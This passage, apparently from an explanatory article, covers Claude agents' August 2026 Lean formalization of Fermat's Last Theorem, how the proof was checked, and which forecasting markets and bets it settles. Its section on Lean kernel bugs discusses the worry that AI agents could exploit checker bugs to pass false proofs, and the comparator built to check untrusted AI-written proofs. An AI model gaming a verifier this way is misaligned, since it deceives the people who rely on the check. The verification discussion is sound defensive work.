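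The proof of FLT is almost 90 times as long as the largest of the platform's earlier projects that Chen and colleagues report. In that project, six agents formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms (methods for making repeated choices under uncertainty) in 13 days and 151,000 lines.

### An older route than Imperial's

Claude followed the 154-page exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor rather than the modern variant that Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat’s Last Theorem* calls a "21st century proof". Anthropic does not explain why. One likely reason is that the older argument was already fully written up, whereas Buzzard did not expect a clear blueprint of his version until the end of 2026.

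The agents had to build a great deal of theory that Mathlib lacked. Claude's list includes modular curves, the Galois representations that come from modular forms, and the deformation rings used in modularity lifting. The agents limited the work by choosing definitions suited to this one proof. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers behind it. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular elliptic curve geometrically, for instance as one with a nonconstant map from a certain modular curve. The Lean definition requires only a modular form whose coefficients match the curve's point counts. Asher found no proof in the code connecting the two definitions, and FLT can be proved without one.

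### The run, day by day

The table lists the main results in the order in which the agents finished them, according to Anthropic's timeline.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Existence of the Taylor–Wiles primes, auxiliary primes used in modularity lifting |
| August 8 | No elliptic curve over the rationals has a rational point of order 19 (one case of Mazur's theorem); Wiles's switch from the prime 3 to the prime 5 |
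| August 11 | The Frey curve's representation is irreducible (from Mazur's work) |
| August 14 | The central step of Ribet's theorem |
| August 17, 11:05 am | The Langlands–Tunnell theorem, in the case needed |
| August 17, 10:00 pm | Modularity lifting, Ribet's theorem and FLT |

The agents proved theorems faster as the run went on. They had proved about 2,100 by August 8 and more than 10,000 by August 12, and roughly two thirds of the total came in the last six days. Earlier work sometimes made later steps much easier. At noon on August 16, an agent took over a step of the Langlands–Tunnell argument that another agent had estimated would take weeks. It finished in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because one of its earlier proofs contained the hard part in a different form.

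Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false ones early. At 10:10 am on August 15, the agents found a false statement. They corrected it, and by 12:54 pm they had proved the whole branch of the argument it belonged to.

The reviewers made mistakes too. On the morning of August 17, one approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to a different lemma, and the reviewer who had approved it found that its argument canceled a map on the wrong side of an equation. Lean would not have accepted a proof of either lemma, so the reviews mainly saved the agents from wasting time on false lemmas.

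### Mazur's theorem, from statement to use

The agents broke Mazur's theorem, a deep result, into parts. One card on the platform contained the claim that the Frey curve's representation modulo p is irreducible, which Ribet's theorem requires.

If it were not, the Frey curve or a related curve would have a rational point of order p. Mazur used the modular curve X₀(p) to study such points. Each ordinary point of X₀(p) represents an elliptic curve with a chosen subgroup of order p. X₀(p) also has two special points, the cusps, labelled 0 and ∞. An elliptic curve with a rational point of order p gives a rational point x on X₀(p). The difference x − ∞ is an element of the Jacobian of X₀(p), a group attached to the curve. Mazur worked with a simplified version of this group, the Eisenstein quotient.

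The central step uses three facts, and the agents gave each its own card:

- The Eisenstein quotient has only finitely many rational points, so x − ∞ has finite order in it.
- If an element of finite order becomes zero modulo one of the primes used in the argument, it was zero to begin with.
- The difference between the cusps, 0 − ∞, is not zero in the quotient. Its order is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms.

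Now suppose that x becomes the cusp ∞ modulo 3 but the cusp 0 modulo some other prime ℓ. Then x − ∞ is zero modulo 3, so it must be zero. Modulo ℓ, the same element becomes 0 − ∞, so 0 − ∞ is zero modulo ℓ and therefore zero in the quotient, which is a contradiction. The point of order p must then behave the same way at every prime where the elliptic curve degenerates, and the rest of Mazur's argument rules that out too.

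Peng had asked the agents to "push" Mazur's theorem to get it done soon. At 6:14 am on August 11, an agent was stuck on the card about elements of finite order. It had to classify objects called line bundles on the curve that X₀(p) becomes modulo p, which is two lines glued together at several points. Its geometric approach wasn't working, so it switched to a theorem of John Milnor's that turns the gluing into algebra. That evening the agents proved that the Eisenstein quotient has only finitely many rational points, which also closed the card on irreducibility.

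About five hours later, a remark from a human reviewer led one agent to reread the finished statements and work out that the proof had followed Mazur's 1977 proof of his theorem on torsion points. Mazur's 1978 paper on a related question uses a different method.

After the irreducibility result, the other parts of the proof took another six days, and the last of them were finished together on August 17. Every theorem that depended on the final open statement already had a proof that assumed the results beneath it. When the platform accepted that statement at 10:00 pm, the status of modularity lifting, Ribet's theorem and FLT therefore changed to "proved" within seconds. Twenty-five minutes later, an agent told the team that the honest description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

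### The primes below 17

Mazur's argument works only when 0 − ∞ is different from zero, which requires the numerator of (p − 1)/12, in lowest terms, to be greater than 1. For p = 5, 7 and 13, the fraction is 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the numerator is 1 and there is no contradiction. The argument works for 11, where the fraction is 5/6. From 17 upward, the fraction is greater than 1, so the numerator must be too. Buzzard describes Claude's main argument as covering p ≥ 17, which leaves the odd primes 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

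A much older proof covers these. In the mid-nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer split xᵖ + yᵖ into p factors by using complex pth roots of 1. But factorization into primes may not be unique in the resulting number system. A whole number called the class number measures how badly uniqueness fails. If p does not divide the class number, p is a *regular* prime, and Kummer could complete the proof of FLT for that exponent.

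The smallest irregular prime is 37, so every odd prime below 17 is regular. Best, Birkbeck and colleagues (2025) had already formalized the theorem for regular primes in *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*. The hardest part was Kummer's lemma. The modern proof derives it from class field theory, but Best and colleagues used theorems of David Hilbert because that approach was easier to formalize. Claude's proof builds on their code.

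### What people contributed

People chose the target, built the platform, and wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Anthropic says that during the run they occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics. Besides the instruction about Mazur's theorem, the company quotes one other message from Peng: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Peng was asking for a version of the Jacobian that makes sense modulo primes, which Mazur's argument needs. Peng gave no hint about how to construct one, but did direct the agents to something that much of the proof depended on.

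Before the run, the team abandoned its earlier way of working and moved to Prove2Me, which was probably its most important decision. The agents had not recovered from their confusion by themselves.

The agents also relied on a lot of earlier human work, including Mathlib and the published papers. The first part of the proof, which reduces FLT to a statement about Frey curves, follows the Imperial project's blueprint. The agents adapted 106 files, with credit, from that project and from the code for regular primes.

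Outsiders cannot check exactly how independent the agents were. Anthropic has published the finished code and excerpts from the agents' reasoning, most of which Claude chose. It has not published the full logs or a complete list of the messages people sent, and it removed the agents' notes from the code before release because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping.

Anthropic has not published the cost either. Buzzard wondered whether the company had spent more in 11 days than his grant provides for five years. Estimates scaled up from other projects by lines of code range from about $34,000, at the flat subscription rates behind the bandit textbook, to $10 million, at the metered prices Meta reported. As a partial check, six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at an assumed price of $50 per million. That excludes everything the agents read, the computers that compiled the Lean code,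 and the failed attempts.

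## How can anyone tell that 13 million lines prove the theorem?

Reading Claude's proof at one line per second, without breaks, would take about five months. Anthropic acknowledged in the project's documentation that nobody had refereed the proof as mathematics. To accept it, though, people only need to know that the final statement in Lean is Fermat's Last Theorem, that the proof assumes nothing beyond the usual axioms, and that the program that checked the steps works correctly.

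That program is the kernel, a small part of Lean. Users write proofs with many other tools, any of which may have bugs, but Lean accepts a theorem only if the kernel accepts every step of the finished proof.

### The final statement

Asher reproduces the final theorem from Claude's code. With its assumptions reordered and relabelled, it reads:

```
theorem fermat_last_theorem (a b c n : ℕ)
    (h1 : 0 < a) (h2 : 0 < b) (h3 : 0 < c) (h4 : 3 ≤ n) :
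    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The Imperial project's version defines the three numbers as positive integers. Here a, b, c and n are natural numbers, assumptions `h1` to `h3` require a, b and c to be greater than 0, and `h4` requires n to be at least 3. The last line is the conclusion, which holds for every choice of numbers that meets the assumptions.

The conditions on a, b and c are needed because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard shows that without them the statement still looks like FLT and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false, because a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample.

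A mistake like this shows up as soon as somebody tries to prove the statement, because no proof will compile. Making the statement too weak is more dangerous, because a proof can then compile without establishing the theorem. For example, if Claude's version had also required n to be a multiple of 4, Fermat's own argument for n = 4 would have been enough to prove it. The statement is only a few lines long, so a reader can see that it contains no such condition.

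The reader also has to know that the symbols have their usual meanings. Loreaux's spoof file redefines the power sign, but it would look normal to anyone who read only the theorem.

### The axioms

An axiom in Lean is a statement that the user declares without proof. Lean's *Axioms* warns that a false axiom undermines every proof that uses it. Anyone could "prove" FLT by declaring it an axiom. Lean therefore tracks the axioms behind each theorem, including those inherited from other theorems, and prints the list on request. Lean treats the placeholder `sorry` as a special axiom, so a gap anywhere beneath the final theorem would also appear in the list, even from thousands of files away.

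For Claude's proof the list has three entries, which are Lean's standard axioms and the ones Mathlib itself relies on:

- **`propext`**: two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- **`Quot.sound`**: when one groups objects by some relation, related objects become equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 do when one treats them as the same fraction.
- **`Classical.choice`**: one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty, even without a rule for picking it.

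Mathematicians use all three principles routinely, and they cannot lead to a contradiction unless standard set theory does.

### How Anthropic checked the proof

The platform's "Proved" mark on the evening of August 17 did not yet establish all this, because Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately. Somebody still had to confirm that the proofs fitted together and that no theorem depended on itself through a long chain of other theorems.

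Anthropic reports that its team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source the next morning, outside the platform. On August 19 the team built them as a single Lean project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on any `sorry` or on any axiom other than the standard three. The build also derives Mathlib's statement of FLT from Claude's, so a reader who trusts Mathlib's reviewers doesn't have to rely on Claude's wording of the theorem.

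How much more checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts that may be intended to mislead. The stricter checks meant for the second kind are safer for code that an AI wrote and nobody has read, even if there is no sign of cheating.

Anthropic used a tool built for such cases, the comparator. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops Lean, wrote it for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. A person who wants to check a proof first writes a short reference file with the statement they care about and no proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then does the following:

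1. It compiles the reference file and the submitted proof in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do to the rest of the computer.
2. It exports both in a simple format and checks that the two statements are the same, along with every definition they use.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms on a permitted list.
4. It runs the entire submitted proof through Lean's kernel again.

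The spoof file would fail at the second step, because it defines the power sign differently from the reference file. For FLT, the reference file imported only Mathlib, so nothing Claude wrote could change what the statement meant. The comparator found that the statements matched and that the proof used no extra axioms, and the kernel accepted the proof.

Anthropic also ran nanoda, a separate version of the kernel that other programmers wrote in a different language, Rust. The team sped it up with small, published patches that don't change the logical rules. Nanoda accepted every definition and theorem.

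### Buzzard's own test

Anthropic ran all these checks on its own work, though mostly with other people's tools. It also asked Buzzard to look at the code. He tried to compile it in a sandbox on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

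The code compiled there, and Buzzard found that it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. Anthropic says compiling it takes just under six hours on a machine of that size. Buzzard then ran the comparator himself and reported on Xena that "it checks out". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* quotes his verdict that the code proves the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

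Buzzard used a computer that Anthropic provided, so his test was not completely independent of the company. But he has spent years working on the same theorem and had good reason to look for a problem. The code is public, so anyone who can rent a similar machine for a day can repeat the test.

### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

Buzzard set out a general procedure in November 2026, after OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Some people thought that the papers with code had to be correct. Others pointed to bugs in Lean and to the tendency of AI models to cheat, and thought the code told them very little. Buzzard disagreed with both and proposed that readers ask four questions about any Lean project, especially one written by AI. As Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes them, the questions are:

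- "Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?"
- "does the code compile?"
- "does the code prove the theorem as stated?"
- "does the code exploit a bug in Lean’s official kernel?"

Someone who understands the mathematics has to check that the statement in the code matches the theorem it is meant to prove. Software can do most of the checking on every other question. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

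Buzzard had no reason to think that the rest of OpenAI's code would fail his tests, but for many of the papers nobody had yet run those tests. Claude's proof of FLT had been through the equivalent checks by the day Anthropic announced it.

### Why FLT is unusually easy to judge

The statement of FLT uses only whole numbers, addition, powers and inequality. Their definitions are among the most heavily used in Lean, so someone would have noticed an error in them long ago. The difficult objects, such as modular curves and Galois representations, appear only in the proof, so defining one of them badly could not change what the theorem means. A person can therefore judge what Claude proved without knowing any of the mathematics used in the proof.

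Many important theorems don't have this advantage, because even stating them takes a lot of new code. One of Buzzard's examples is the Hodge conjecture, an open problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of it relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which lacked some of the necessary definitions. Somebody would have to check all the new definitions before accepting a proof of that statement as a proof of the conjecture.

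Another is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, for which the company Axiom has announced a formal proof. The theorem lists every such group, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. The file that states it imports more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thought by far the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it.

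This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because garbling the definition of one sporadic group would probably leave the real group off the list, making the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But a definition loose enough to let in groups that don't belong would weaken the theorem and could go unnoticed. A proof rules out errors that make a statement false, but not errors that make it too easy to prove. For FLT, a reader can rule out the second kind in a minute or two.

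### Whether the code follows the published proof

A Lean proof of FLT shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show that every page of the papers behind it is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates two tasks that are both called autoformalization. The first is to produce any Lean proof that compiles, given a correct Lean statement and a written proof. The second is to translate the whole text faithfully, including each definition and each step of the argument. An AI doing the first task can change the argument, and Lean will still accept the proof if the new argument is valid.

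Their main example is OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program could guarantee a faithful translation of every text. This worst-case result leaves open how well a careful comparison of one particular text can do.

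Asher attempted such a comparison for FLT two days after the announcement. He selected parts of the papers that Claude's proof follows and had AI agents compare them with the code in two passes. In the first, an agent compared the paper's statements and constructions with those in Lean and reported where they agreed and differed. In the second, another agent checked the report against both the paper and the code, challenged apparent mismatches, and looked for definitions the first agent had overlooked.

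One difference is in the definition of a modular Galois representation modulo p. In the exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, the representation must be the same as one that comes from a modular form. Claude's definition covers only Frey curves and does not mention representations. It requires a modular form whose coefficients agree, modulo p, with the numbers found by counting points on the curve, except at certain primes. Deriving the exposition's version from this agreement requires a further argument, which Asher's audit did not establish in Lean.

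None of the differences Asher investigated turned out to be an error in the literature or the code. However, AI agents made the comparisons and covered only selected passages, so they may have missed something. Asher gave the page and the exact piece of code for each comparison, so a specialist can check them fairly easily. Buzzard, who knows the literature well, also thought the formalization faithfully followed the early papers on the proof.

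These differences matter to anyone who wants to cite Claude's version of Ribet's theorem or of modularity, but they do not affect FLT, because the final statement uses none of the specialized definitions.

### Trusting a checker instead of an argument

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects to treating a Lean check as knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

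By the same standard, very few people have ever known that FLT is true. Most mathematicians accept Wiles's proof because a small number of experts checked it. Buzzard attended the first of Wiles's three lectures in 1993 as a graduate student, found it "completely incomprehensible" and skipped the other two. With Lean, people rely on a program instead, and anybody with a large enough computer can run it again or use a different checker. Friedman is right that this gives the reader no understanding of why the theorem holds, but it does give good grounds for believing it, arguably better than the word of a few referees.

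### Bugs in Lean

The kernel is software, so it can contain bugs. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Lean's developers released a fix in July 2026 for a bug that could let a false theorem past the kernel, even with the comparator. Nanoda did not have this bug, but the developers warned that a single false proof could get past both the kernel and nanoda by exploiting a separate bug in each.

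In September, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which reported a flaw outside the kernel that let a false "proof" of FLT pass some versions of Lean. The developers fixed the flaw within days. A public $256 wager followed on whether, within the next year, an AI-generated false proof would survive expert scrutiny for at least 48 hours.

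Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for many years people found very few serious bugs in the kernel, until AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. There was then a short spike of discoveries in Lean and other proof assistants. Some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a difficult proof. Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being explicitly asked to.

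Claude's proof doesn't look like the work of an agent that had found such a shortcut. A bug that lets through one false theorem usually lets through any theorem, so an agent that knew of one could have finished in a few lines. Instead, the agents proved 29,500 theorems and kept getting stuck on statements that turned out to be false. An agent may still have run into a bug by accident somewhere in the proof without anyone noticing.

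Independent checkers are a good defense against both possibilities. Different people wrote nanoda and the official kernel, in different programming languages, so the two are unlikely to share the same mistake. Both would have had to miss an accidental error in Claude's proof. A deliberate error would have required a separate bug in each, as the developers warned in July, and every additional checker makes that harder.

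In October, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now came with four additional kernels, which users could run with a single command to recheck their work. One of these, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. In November, people used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

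Even con-leche depends on other software. Claude wrote it and its proof of correctness under Breitner's close supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked that proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version is another of the four kernels.

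The size of Claude's proof makes it harder to verify with outside checkers. De Moura cited it as an example of a project too large for the current method, which exports the whole development and rechecks it from the beginning. He wants a more compact export format and checkers that recheck only the parts that changed. Until those exist, most people will have to rely on the checks that Anthropic and Buzzard have already run.

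## Which prediction markets and public bets does the proof settle?

Claude's proof probably settles one public forecasting question about FLT, with a deadline at the end of 2028. It would also win Urban the bet he offered in 2021. A finished proof of FLT does not by itself meet the conditions of the other questions and bets.

Several of the questions are on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events with a play currency called mana (Ṁ). A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone willing to pay up to Ṁ0.09 for a share therefore thinks the event has about a 9% chance of happening, and the site displays the price as a probability. The person who creates a question writes its resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether it ends as YES or NO.

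### The 2026 question and its Mathlib condition

Manifold's *Will Fermat's last theorem proof be completely formalized in Lean in 2026?* resolves YES only if the official Mathlib repository contains a complete formalization of FLT by December 31, 2026, which is a stricter condition than the title suggests. Special cases, such as the proof for regular primes, do not count. The market's price was 11% on March 8, when 13 people had traded, and 9% on May 9, when 15 had.

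One trader asked in the comments whether everyone could accept a proof that nobody had merged into Mathlib. Buzzard replied that this was "almost certainly what will happen, at least initially". He moves code from his own project into Mathlib slowly, because the library's maintainers are fussier than he is. He said that in other large projects, many of the basic facts end up in Mathlib but the main theorem often does not. For example, plenty of material from Floris van Doorn's formalization of Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, was going into the library, but as far as Buzzard knew, nobody planned to add the theorem itself.

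The trader, who had just bought Ṁ20 of NO, pointed out that the creator wanted to measure whether a finished formalization existed, but the criteria depended on what Mathlib merges. The creator agreed, but in January 2026 refused to change the terms because that would harm people who had already bet. This was fair to the traders, but it left the question with a misleading title.

Claude's proof does not meet the Mathlib condition. Without boilerplate, it is 10.5 million lines long, and Mathlib's contributors would need about 40 years to add that much at the library's average pace so far. A cleaned-up version would be much shorter, but in early December there were less than four weeks left, so the question will almost certainly resolve NO.

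Experienced formalizers also have reasons not to hurry. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathized with that aim but were "deeply concerned" by calls to pursue it as fast as possible. They argued that a badly done effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

### Why 9% was not the chance of a proof

For FLT to enter Mathlib in 2026, somebody had to finish a proof and the maintainers then had to merge it before the deadline. In symbols:

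P(merged in 2026) = P(proof finished in 2026) × P(merged in 2026, given a finished proof)

The price of 9% is an estimate of the left-hand side. To get from there to the chance of a proof, one needs to know how likely a merge would be once the proof was finished:

| Chance of a merge in time, given a proof | Chance of a proof implied by a 9% price |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 45% |
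| 10% | 90% |

The price alone therefore implied only that the chance of a proof was at least 9%. After Buzzard's comment, traders had good reason to think a merge very unlikely. A trader who put the chance of one at 5% should not have paid more than Ṁ0.05 for a YES share, even if certain that a proof was coming.

The Mathlib condition will also distort any later scoring of these forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If the question resolves NO, a forecast of 9% will get a very good score of 0.008. The same forecast would have gotten a very poor score of 0.83 if the question had been whether a proof would exist by the end of the year. Someone who read only the title and thought a proof very unlikely would therefore get credit for a good forecast.

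### FLT by the end of 2028

Manifold's *Which theorems will be officially formally proven in Lean* covers a list of theorems in one market, with a deadline of December 31, 2028. The market's probability for Fermat's Last Theorem was 34% on May 24, 2025, when ten people had traded on the list. It had risen to 78% by October 30, with 15 traders, and fallen to 63% by April 19, 2026, with 22.

A proof counts if it is in Lean's main library, or in a public repository that has been "merged or accepted by the Lean community". The criteria do not specify who decides this, but there is strong evidence that the community has accepted the proof. After his own checks, Buzzard congratulated Anthropic on his Xena blog for completing Wiedijk's list, and de Moura treats the proof as one that Lean's checkers should be able to handle.

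These people have accepted the code as a correct proof. Nobody has accepted it for inclusion in Mathlib, but the phrase "merged or accepted" does not seem to require that. So the question should resolve YES for FLT, more than two years before its deadline.

### The full modularity theorem

Manifold's market *Will we have a formalized proof of the Modularity theorem by 2029-05-01?* requires a "full formal proof" in Lean or a similar language that anyone can download. The proof does not have to be merged or accepted by anyone. The market's probability was 65% on July 2, 2025, and 74% on October 14, with 28 traders on both dates.

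A proof of FLT need not settle this question, because FLT requires modularity only for the Frey curve, which is semistable. An elliptic curve that degenerates modulo a prime either crosses itself or has a sharp point there, and a semistable curve never has a sharp point. The curve y² = x³ + 5x + 5 is not semistable, because modulo 5 it becomes y² = x³, which has a sharp point at the origin.

The full modularity theorem covers this curve and infinitely many others that the semistable case does not. Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor completed the proof for all elliptic curves over the rationals in 2001, six years after Wiles's paper. Claude's agents had no reason to formalize the full theorem, and the modularity result that Asher describes in their code is the semistable one.

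Some traders understood this long before the proof. Buzzard's grant had encouraged one of them, though it runs until five months after the question closes. Another replied that the grant was for reducing FLT to results known in the 1980s, and that Wiles had proved only the semistable case of the modularity theorem. This trader thought the general case was probably hard enough that a project focused on FLT would not prioritize it.

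As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a formal proof of the full theorem, so the question is still open. Claude's proof makes a YES considerably more likely. The proof of the full theorem also uses modularity lifting, and the agents have built much of the theory behind it. But they often proved results only in the form that FLT needs, so somebody would have to generalize them before adding the later arguments.

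People could also dispute which definition of modularity a formal proof must use, because the question does not specify whether it has to be the geometric one or can be the one in Claude's code. Mathematicians know that the two are equivalent.

### Marcus's challenge to Elon Musk

The broadest bets are about whether AI can formalize any published proof it is given. They began with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI. In 2022, Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the range and flexibility of human intelligence, by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*.

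Marcus listed five things that he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029:

1. Watch a movie and explain accurately what is going on.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
5. Take "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and convert them into a form that a computer can verify.

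Marcus ordered the tasks from the easiest for most people to those that need the most expertise. Musk would win if AI could do at least three. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do them all.

The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa was the first of several people to match the stake. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicized the larger offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk did not reply, so there is no bet to settle. If he had accepted, formalizing FLT would have been evidence on only one of the three tasks needed to win.

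### Forecasts on arbitrary proofs

Two forecasting sites turned the last of Marcus's predictions into a separate question. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them. Its question, *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs*, has a deadline at the end of 2029. On November 17, 2025, the median of 127 forecasters was 85% and the mean was about 75%, which suggests that a minority thought success much less likely.

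Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* has a more exact test. An AI must be able to translate at least 75% of the proofs posted in 2029 to the mathematics sections of arXiv, where researchers share new papers. The market stood at 83%, with 98 traders, apparently in mid-2025. Manifold will decide the outcome without Marcus. Nothing done in 2026 can formally settle the question, because the papers in the test do not exist yet.

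For both questions, the FLT formalization is one very demanding example. It shows that an AI can follow a proof through many layers of references and build the theory that Mathlib lacks. It is weak evidence of a success rate, because Anthropic chose this theorem and tried several times before succeeding. A test on arbitrary proofs would have to count the failures as well.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

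Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage needs at least a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even on average.

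In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a much lower chance, 17%. The site's forecast for arbitrary proofs before 2030 was 90% at the time. The two forecasts are compatible because the bet ends two years earlier and includes tasks such as writing Pulitzer-caliber books and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus expected no single system to solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

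The last of the ten tasks has almost the same wording as Marcus's 2022 prediction. The AI must take "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature written in natural language" and put them into "a symbolic form suitable for symbolic verification". But a footnote makes the test easier and more precise, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns with Ernest Davis, who had framed the original challenge. The AI must formalize 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and succeed on all of them. Each paper may cite only material that is already in formal libraries or can be traced back to them by reading at most N additional pages. The bettors left N to be announced.

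A perfect score is much harder to reach than Manifold's threshold. If a system formalizes 75% of papers and each attempt is independent, its chance of getting 20 in a row is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. It would need a success rate of nearly 97% to have an even chance. But the footnote excludes papers that rest on a lot of unformalized work, and those are likely to be the hardest.

The proof of FLT would probably be one of the excluded papers, unless the judges set N in the thousands. Claude has therefore done something harder than any item the test is likely to contain, but it has not shown the reliability the test requires.

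Claude's proof could also make more papers eligible, if the judges count the new code as an existing library. Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations are now robust enough for others to build on. The code would help less with papers that cite Mazur's or Ribet's theorem in full, because Claude proved only the cases it needed.

Cost may matter too. Marcus and Brundage suggested a guideline of at most about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. If the $1 million covers all 20 papers, it comes to $50,000 each. Rough estimates of the cost of the FLT proof alone range from below $1 million to above it. The judges have broad discretion over all of this, and the bet stays open until the end of 2027.

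### How the proof fares under each condition

None of the Manifold questions about FLT or modularity requires an AI to write the proof. A human team's proof would also have counted, so the prices were never forecasts about AI alone. The wagers on arbitrary proofs do require an AI. By Anthropic's account of the run, Claude's proof would meet that requirement.

| Condition | Where it applies | Does the August 2026 proof meet it? |
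|---|---|---|
| A complete formal proof of FLT exists | Urban's offered bet | Yes |
| The Lean community accepts the proof | Manifold, FLT by the end of 2028 | Very probably |
| Mathlib contains the proof | Manifold, FLT in 2026 | No, and a merge by December 31 is very unlikely |
| The proof covers modularity for all elliptic curves over the rationals | Manifold, modularity by May 2029 | No, only the semistable case |
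| An AI does the formalization | Metaculus and Manifold on arbitrary proofs; Marcus–Brundage | Yes, for this one theorem |
| The AI can formalize arbitrary proofs | Metaculus and Manifold on arbitrary proofs; Marcus–Brundage | One proof cannot show this |

### How much the prices can tell

Very little money was behind the FLT prices, even in play currency. By May 2026, trades on Manifold's 2026 question totaled Ṁ331. The list for 2028 had 18 theorems by April, and trades on all of them together totaled Ṁ988. Each total is less than the Ṁ1,000 that Manifold offers a new user to start trading.

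Prices in such small markets can move a lot without good reason. Between May and October 2025, the price of FLT on the 2028 list rose 44 points, while total trading on the list grew by only Ṁ169. By April 2026 the price had fallen 15 points, even though AI systems had formalized two textbooks and the sphere packing proofs over those months, which should if anything have made a proof of FLT look more likely.

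Some of the prices were also hard to reconcile. In May 2025, traders gave FLT a 34% chance by the end of 2028. Less than six weeks later, they gave the full modularity theorem a 65% chance, with a deadline only four months later than FLT's. A proof of full modularity would not by itself give FLT, which also needs the theorems of Ribet and Mazur. But a team that could formalize modularity for every curve could probably formalize the rest too, so a chance only about half as high for FLT seems too low. The modularity market had much more trading, at Ṁ7,834, though from just 28 people. By October the two prices were close, at 78% for FLT and 74% for modularity.

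The comments were more informative than the prices. Readers of Buzzard's January reply knew that a finished proof would probably not reach Mathlib at first, and commenters discussing modularity had already distinguished the semistable case from the full theorem.

The outcome for FLT is consistent with a 63% forecast, since events with that probability should happen more often than not. But the results for other theorems on the same list suggest that traders underestimated how fast formalization would go. In April 2026, traders had the Poincaré conjecture at 20% and the classification of finite simple groups at 24%. The Poincaré conjecture states that any closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is a three-dimensional sphere. In September, FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) announced a complete proof in Lean, most of which mathematicians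 and AI agents had written within half a month. By November, Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification.

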